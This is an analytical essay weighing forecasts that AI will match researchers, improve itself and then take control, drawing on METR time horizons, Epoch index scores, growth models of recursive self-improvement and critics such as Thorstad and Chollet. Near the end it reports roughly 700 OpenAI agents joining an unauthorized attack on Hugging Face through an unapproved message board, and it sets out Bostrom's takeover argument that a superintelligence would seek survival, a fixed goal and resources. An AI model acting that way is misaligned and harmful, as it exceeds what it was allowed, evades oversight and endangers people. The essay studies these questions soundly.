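The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one number. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The single number hides differences between fields, since Astra led in mathematics with a record score but trailed Fable by three points in software.

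Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend, but the index is not wholly independent evidence, because both scales rely heavily on the same kind of tests.

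Individual benchmarks have quickly become too easy for the best models. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98 percent for Astra, and Epoch, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch had corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems between the two results, so the scores come from different versions of the test.

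Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules players must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up. It saturated the benchmark only in a set-up that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, where it scored 99.9 percent.

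Scores like these disprove predictions that the tests would stay difficult for years, but they are weaker evidence of general ability. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems by reinforcement learning, which automatically rewards it for each success, but they have no equally easy way to reward it for choosing a good research question.

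Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If he is right, calling progress "exponential" describes the scale as much as the machines. Fithian's flat stretch is an example. An extrapolation can avoid this objection by forecasting only when models will pass a particular kind of test, but it must still assume that future doublings will be no harder than past ones.

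### Extending the line to a working year

A system that could complete projects of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, could plausibly match people at research. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. If those doublings start in March 2026, systems would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in mid-2028 at four months per doubling, and in early 2030 at the long-run rate of about 207 days.

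In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview a starting 80 percent horizon of four hours. Reaching a working year from there would take a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings.

| Doubling time | 50 percent success, from 16 hours | 80 percent success, from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | May 2028 |
| four months | mid-2028 | March 2029 |
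| 207 days | early 2030 | spring 2031 |

If the true 80 percent value in March was three hours, the dates in the last column slip by one to three months.

All six dates fall before December 2032, so the choice between the published growth rates, which forecasters dispute, matters less than it seems to. Even a much slower trend could meet that deadline. The 81 months from March 2026 to December 2032 leave room for seven doublings at eleven and a half months each, nearly three times the recent doubling time, or nine doublings at nine months each. However, the later premises also need some of that time, and a system that first matched researchers in November 2032 would come too late to support the six-year claim.

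So a sceptic about the first premise needs to show either that the trend will slow sharply or that a system with a one-year time horizon on METR's tasks would still fall short of human researchers, and there are serious arguments for both.

### Whether the trend will last

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) and later papers that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Apparent exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, and it slows as it nears a ceiling. He is right that this must eventually happen to AI, but early data cannot reveal the ceiling. On the standard S-curve, a quantity at a tenth of its maximum is still growing at 90 percent of its initial percentage rate, so a forecaster who sees no slowdown may be anywhere in the bottom part of the curve. Modis's own fit placed the peak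 rate of change at about the time he was writing, and that estimate has not become more convincing since.

Measurements up to late 2026 show no clear bend in the trend. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

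AI progress also shows signs of accelerating. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

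Outsiders can do little to check this finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR itself acknowledged that its index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. One company could double its speed while the industry's frontier advances at the steady 14 points a year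 that Epoch finds.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that scientists would have to understand how minds work before they could write software as capable as a mind, and that faster computers would not help much with this. They expected progress to slow because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge and the more elaborate theories they need to go further.

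Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because the genome, which contains the instructions for building it, is small. Developments over the following decade provided a better answer to his critics. Developers of language models trained large networks on vast amounts of text without waiting for a theory of cognition, and the networks developed abilities that nobody had explained. The difficulty of understanding cognition may well slow brain science, but AI has so far advanced without that understanding. A similar difficulty could still slow AI if progress comes to depend on understanding what happens inside the networks, for instance to make them reliable.

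The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the curve-fitting in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025). The forecast behind *AI 2027* started from METR's horizons but gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...), so the distance to the goal hardly matters. Fifteen doublings would take about 32 months and thirty about 38, although thirty doublings produce a horizon more than 30,000 times as long. The physicist found that even an absurdly short starting horizon barely delayed the model's predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, and that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

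The AI Futures Project accepted part of the criticism and revised its model. It still defends some acceleration, arguing that a worker who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may take new abilities. That is plausible, but it does not justify a figure of 10 percent. titotal's critique removes most of the model's apparent support for 2027. It weakens the six-year claim less, because the dates in the table assume constant doubling times rather than superexponential growth.

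In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the costs of AI agents, the systems that carry out such tasks, were also rising exponentially. If a model can do jobs twice as long but at more than twice the cost, its work costs more per hour, and the growth in task length may partly reflect how much money developers are willing to spend. Ord found tentative evidence that hourly costs are rising. He has also argued that recent gains owe much to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that would be hard to repeat. When reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget, companies could increase it tenfold cheaply, but once it makes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

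OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000.

But the same researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. The premise concerns a handful of rich laboratories, which can pay prices that would deter an ordinary firm. The price of any fixed level of performance has also tended to fall quickly after a model first reaches it. On this evidence, cost is more likely to slow growth than to prevent AI from ever matching researchers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face major bottlenecks over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence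 in that conclusion.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine. One of his arguments is that they produce text piece by piece, and each piece may contain an error. If the risk is 1 percent per piece and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance of a flawless result is 37 percent after 100 pieces and under 1 percent after 500, which would make long projects infeasible.

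The arithmetic is correct, but METR's series counts against the assumption that models cannot correct their mistakes or make fewer of them. A model can run a program, see it fail and repair it. Even without repair, halving the risk of error at each step doubles the length of job a model can finish at the same success rate. LeCun also argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan. This objection is stronger against robots than against the automation of AI research, which is done mostly on computers, although it does take planning.

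### Whether test tasks resemble research

The remaining objection is that the trend is real but does not measure research ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. A typical benchmark task is self-contained and a program can score the result, whereas in a laboratory a colleague may describe the problem badly, the existing code is messy, and nobody can say for months whether the idea was good. METR never claimed that benchmark tasks were equivalent to laboratory work, and when it announced its first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that models could not reliably do even simple remote office work.

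METR's study of other fields gives some reason to think that the trend extends beyond software, though time horizons differ widely between fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. The data for many of these fields were poorer.

By late 2026, researchers were testing models directly on professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, which is ordinary work for a METR researcher, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical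 arguments. The tests are small, but they bear directly on the premise, because AI research requires deciding which experiments deserve a laboratory's computing power.

OpenAI's figures come from its own research work. Between March and October, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of slightly under one hour in March and slightly over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. However, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. By this rough estimate, the horizon on real work is growing nearly as fast as the horizon on the benchmark, but from a much lower base.

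Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from the 80 percent level, where he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to the problem, and an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap unexplained. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Four months is a short period, however, from which to infer a growth rate.

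A constant gap would only delay the result, but the delay matters because the claim has a deadline. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes about thirteen doublings. Counted from October 2026, they would end in late 2029 if each took 89 days, in early 2031 if each took four months, and in early 2034 if each took 207 days. At the slowest rate, the first premise would come true more than a year too late for the six-year claim, and at four months it would leave less than two years for everything else the claim requires. A working year may be too strict a test, since much of a researcher's job consists of shorter tasks. If the bar were one month, or about 167 hours, the slowest rate would reach it in January 2032.

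## The argument that AI will improve itself

A laboratory with an AI as good as its own researchers could use it to develop the next AI. If that AI was better at research, it could build a better one still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The second premise of the six-year claim is that it will reach superintelligence within a few years. It might not, because each round could bring a smaller gain than the last or take longer. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore usually predict an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in capability comes sooner than the one before.

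### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's 1965 argument comes down to three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so machine intelligence would explode.

The second step follows from the first. Good thought the explosion followed "unquestionably", but it need not, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine would improve on the one before, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who built the first.

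The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that critics could see which step they had to deny:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If it does, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

He counts a system as superintelligent only if it is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His time scales are loose enough that a reader can accept his whole argument and still reject the six-year claim. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. He also wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before 2040.

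For the second step, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces intelligence but isn't extendible, and neither is copying a brain into a computer, since making the copy more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this step looks more plausible now than in 2010.

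The third step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, gains of 10 percent lead to further gains of 10 percent or more, and the series that stalled at 21 percent continues. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed fairly little, but Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important.

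All three steps hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives. People might lose interest in building such machines or ban them, and the machines might decide that creating successors was against their own interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. But when he raised the possibility of a ban at the West Point military academy, the consensus there was that the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

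He also saw that one ability might improve explosively while others lagged. AI might keep improving its own programming ability without getting much better at diplomacy or war. The six-year claim depends on AI gaining those abilities too, since a system could hardly take control of the world by optimizing code.

### A model of the feedback

Economists have turned the argument into a model whose parameters researchers can try to measure. Let A be software capability, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, or compute. While people still do the research, the model says:

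growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is the research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of capability halves the rate of progress from the same effort.

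Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Twice the capability then supplies twice the research effort, so R rises in step with A and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Here c sets the starting pace. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with capability, which is an intelligence explosion. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and an explosion requires r to be greater than 1.

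Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β fixed at 1, the table gives the total time for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, and for seventeen. (λ can exceed 1 after automation if better software makes the automated researchers cleverer as well as more numerous.)

| λ | r | 10 doublings, first takes 6 months | 17 doublings, first takes 6 months | 10 doublings, first takes 1 month |
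|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 35 months | 42 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 102 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 121 months | 386 months | 20 months |

If the first doubling takes six months, a small change in r determines whether ten doublings fit into six years (72 months). The available time is shorter than that, because AI has to match human researchers first. If that happened in March 2029, one of the dates projected from the trend in time horizons, 45 months would remain, and ten doublings would fit only with the value of r in the top row.

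Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated researcher from a superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 100,000-fold or more, which is about seventeen doublings. If superintelligence requires another increase of that size, the wait grows by seven months if r is 1.2 and by 22 years if r is 0.8.

The last column shows that the starting pace matters as much as r. If automation made research six times as fast on the first day, all three rows would fit after March 2029. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect such a large jump. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

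The assumption of fixed compute matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the model with λ = 0.8 includes that growth and still starts at one doubling in six months, ten doublings take 36 months instead of 121. The added compute runs more copies of the AI, which more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but not a thousandfold gain in three years if compute keeps growing at that rate.

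### Estimates of r

If capability and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures needed to calculate it. For software progress in training on text, the lowest estimate it lists is 1.5-fold a year, at small scale, and the usual figure is threefold. One estimate that covers everything developers do to improve a model is tenfold. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold.

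| Software efficiency per year | Research effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold (staff, low figure) | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold (staff, high figure) | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold (chips) | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3-fold (chips) | 1.9 |

These rows use defensible inputs, but their results fall on both sides of the threshold. Research effort is some mixture of people and chips, and headcounts include sales staff and lawyers. The ratio also comes from a period when companies kept buying more compute, so it may not apply to a laboratory with fixed compute.

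Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), gave r a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

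### Diminishing returns and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that an explosion would follow. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. For that to happen within six years, intelligence would have to double about every seven months.

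Growth that looks explosive can also stop. A model from 1960 fitted past world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has slowed since then, and the United Nations expects the total to level off at around 11 billion.

He expects AI progress to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

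He is right about the trend, but the growth model already includes it as β. An explosion depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and his chip example suggests that it could. The industry doubled transistor counts about 21 times while increasing research effort eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold, in a field that economists cite as a standard case of diminishing returns. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion. None followed in the chip industry because chips don't design their successors unaided and better designs still need factories.

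Commenters under Riley Harris's summary of the paper make a similar point. One cites work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that, once AI can replace human labour and output can pay for more AI, standard growth models predict ever faster growth despite strongly diminishing returns. A reply defends the paper on the grounds that it presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that an argument strong enough to outweigh all five is needed.

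Another of the five objections poses a bigger problem for the growth model. Thorstad cites research showing that exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding. If research ability behaves like this, doubling A will yield far less than twice the research effort. However, part of the effect comes from the scales used, and nobody knows which scale is right for research. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in odds.

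Thorstad also criticizes the arguments he found in the literature. Turing's success came at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* produces an explosion because he assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supports this with Moore's law, treating chip makers' effort as constant when it rose eighteenfold.

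These criticisms succeed, but they don't settle who has the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that until it arrives people should think an explosion very unlikely. One commenter asked what evidence could satisfy him short of the explosion itself. Estimates of r are one kind, because researchers can improve them before an explosion happens. Most of these estimates appeared after he wrote, and they make "very unlikely" hard to defend. But they don't justify confidence that an explosion will happen either, as long as the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

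### One laboratory or many

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an intelligence explosion would be local, with a single project leaving the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could happen in weeks or even hours. He argued that an AI that understood its own design could rewrite it, and that the improved version could do the same. He compared this to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. He also pointed to human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to cities and spacecraft.

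Hanson thought intelligence was a large collection of tools and knowledge with no single secret behind it. Innovators borrow from one another, so a project that invented everything itself would fall behind those that traded. The past accelerations, farming and industry, had spread across many societies and had not let one village conquer the world. He expected another acceleration, in which the economy might double in weeks, but thought the whole world would share in it.

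So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. The best models of OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on the Epoch index, and both companies reached that level with enormous amounts of data, money and compute. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that general learning methods beat the hand-coded knowledge Hanson favoured, and that no AI has yet been able to redesign itself.

The six-year claim doesn't depend on Yudkowsky being right, since several laboratories could cross the threshold together. But a faster pace would make small leads more important. If capability doubles every six months, a company two months ahead has software about 1.26 times as good as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's software four times as good.

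### Whether more intelligence is enough

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, criticized the idea of intelligence behind the argument. He argued that every mind is specialized for a particular body and environment rather than intelligent in general, and that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books and tools. In his view, a brain with twice the capacity in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, yet it has progressed at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists has multiplied.

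The argument about science is a version of the argument about diminishing returns. An important difference is that a better AI model can immediately run as thousands of copies, while a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. The argument about environments is harder to answer in medicine or politics than in AI research, where the environment is a datacentre and a program can check within hours whether an idea worked. It would apply fully if a system that had improved itself inside a datacentre then had to outmanoeuvre armies.

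Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gave several more reasons for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thought a million times faster would still not play chess. Being good at a task is also different from being good at getting better at it, and people have been intelligent for a long time without making themselves much more so. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. If each added item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items.

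The dog example is a good reply to anyone who relies on faster chips alone. It has less force if the first premise is true, because the machines would then have the skills of human researchers, and a thousand years of competent research in one year would be very valuable. Engineers also routinely copy AI models, edit them and test the results, which people cannot do with their own brains. Walsh's point about hard problems applies to exact solutions, but AI research mostly looks for better approximations.

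### Compute for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips could not test most of their ideas.

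Suppose progress depends equally on researchers and experiments. If only the number of researchers grows, its effect on progress is halved, and an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would then take 23 years. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers, r returns to 1.2. The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers must test each idea on a model nearly as large as the best one, and the best one keeps growing, more efficient experiments bring no advantage.

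In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer that question with data. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could easily replace compute, which makes an explosion more likely. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two became strong complements, so a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

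Parts of AI development other than compute could also be bottlenecks. Thorstad points out that if a laboratory can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can go only ten times as fast. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, made one important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened the training as a whole by only 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which it rapidly improves the parts of AI development that are easy to check and is then held back by the rest.

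A commenter under Harris's summary objects that possible bottlenecks don't show that progress will be slow, since every technology has had them and many improved quickly anyway. Researchers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, and those who run short of ideas can buy more compute. This is a good reason to expect that no single shortage will stop progress for long. But a few delays of a year each would be enough to make the six-year claim false.

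Training time sets another limit. Each generation of frontier models takes months to train, so capability cannot double every month unless training becomes much shorter or the gains come from changes that need no new training. Eth and Davidson think both are possible.

### What researchers had observed by late 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025), who teaches management at the University of Tunis, claimed that nobody had observed any of the three steps that would lead from self-improvement to catastrophe: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that engineers cannot fix. On the first, he wrote that experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people had originated every major advance in AI design.

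He also argued that AI was becoming harder to improve. Annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But no model can score above 100 percent on MMLU, and the best models were close to that limit, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving. His stronger argument was that progress depended on humans deciding to spend more, whereas an explosion in the strict sense would continue without those decisions.

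AI does much more of the research now than when he wrote. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

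Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up the research. If writing code takes up 40 percent of a researcher's week, AI that writes all of it instantly makes the research at most 1.7 times as fast. And when AI "leads" a piece of work under supervision, people still decide which work is worth doing.

OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. A laboratory can gain a lot from such systems and still depend on the people who supervise them.

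Outsiders have tested whether AI can do without that supervision. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have appeared since. The failure is still informative because the agents fell short in the part of research that software tests cannot check, and the growth model assumes that AI has taken over all of the research.

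Evidence about the overall pace is mixed. The best evidence that the feedback is real is METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI's help. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, but METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, so the two are compatible. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looked for signs of an intelligence explosion in public data and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading may already be out of date, because OpenAI's later, self-reported figures show its agents' unaided success rising steeply up to October.

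If AI tools cut the time for each advance from eight months to four, and it then stays at four, progress is fast but doesn't feed itself as it would in an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two cases with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another only if this number is above one. Progress can be rapid while the number is below one. The number can also pass one before anyone sees an acceleration, so the smooth curves that El Louadi relied on could not show that the threshold was far away.

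Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close AI is to an intelligence explosion. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in staff or compute, if each additional point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15 percent gain per point would make research four times as productive, while a 9 percent gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. By this estimate, the industry had not reached an intelligence explosion by September 2026, but the gain per point has been rising, and the economists don't rule out that it will reach 15 percent in the near future.

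The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools are much better now, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

El Louadi's claim about the first link therefore still holds when read strictly, because nobody has observed AI improving itself in a sustained way without people. His broader picture, in which AI contributes almost nothing to its own development, no longer holds. Later events also undercut his claim about autonomous strategy. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, coordinating through an unapproved message board. Nobody has observed lethal misalignment.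 El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

A paper by 22 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, offers some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would leave about four and a half years for the second premise. If the first doubling took six months, this would be enough time for ten doublings at r = 1.2 but not quite enough at r = 1. Companies could narrow the range of r considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one of the inputs, the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers.

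## The argument that humans would lose control

The third premise of the six-year claim is that a superintelligence would take control from people. Defenders of this premise argue that such a machine would have reason to do so, and that people would have little say once machines did their work better.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the reasoning that most later versions build on. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. With the conclusion spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

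1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive, to keep its goal unchanged, and to gain knowledge, technology and resources.
3. The first superintelligence might have a lead so large that nobody could stop it from acting on those reasons.
4. A superintelligence that did not care about people might therefore take control from them.

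The first step, the orthogonality thesis, is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that it ought to be good. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would move any fully rational mind, a machine could be a superb planner without the ability to recognize them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

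The orthogonality thesis establishes only what is possible. Companies train their models on human writing, and some human values may come with it, so the result is not a random pick from all possible minds. James Miller's *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) asks whether an AI trained on the internet, which is full of affection for cute cats, would sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain towards its goal. Anyone who doubts that it would is rejecting the thesis as a forecast, though they may still accept it as a point of logic. Miller, the economist who expects people to become obsolete around 2050, doesn't find this wholly comforting, because a more human-like machine might have an interest in torturing people that a machine that wants only paperclips would lack.

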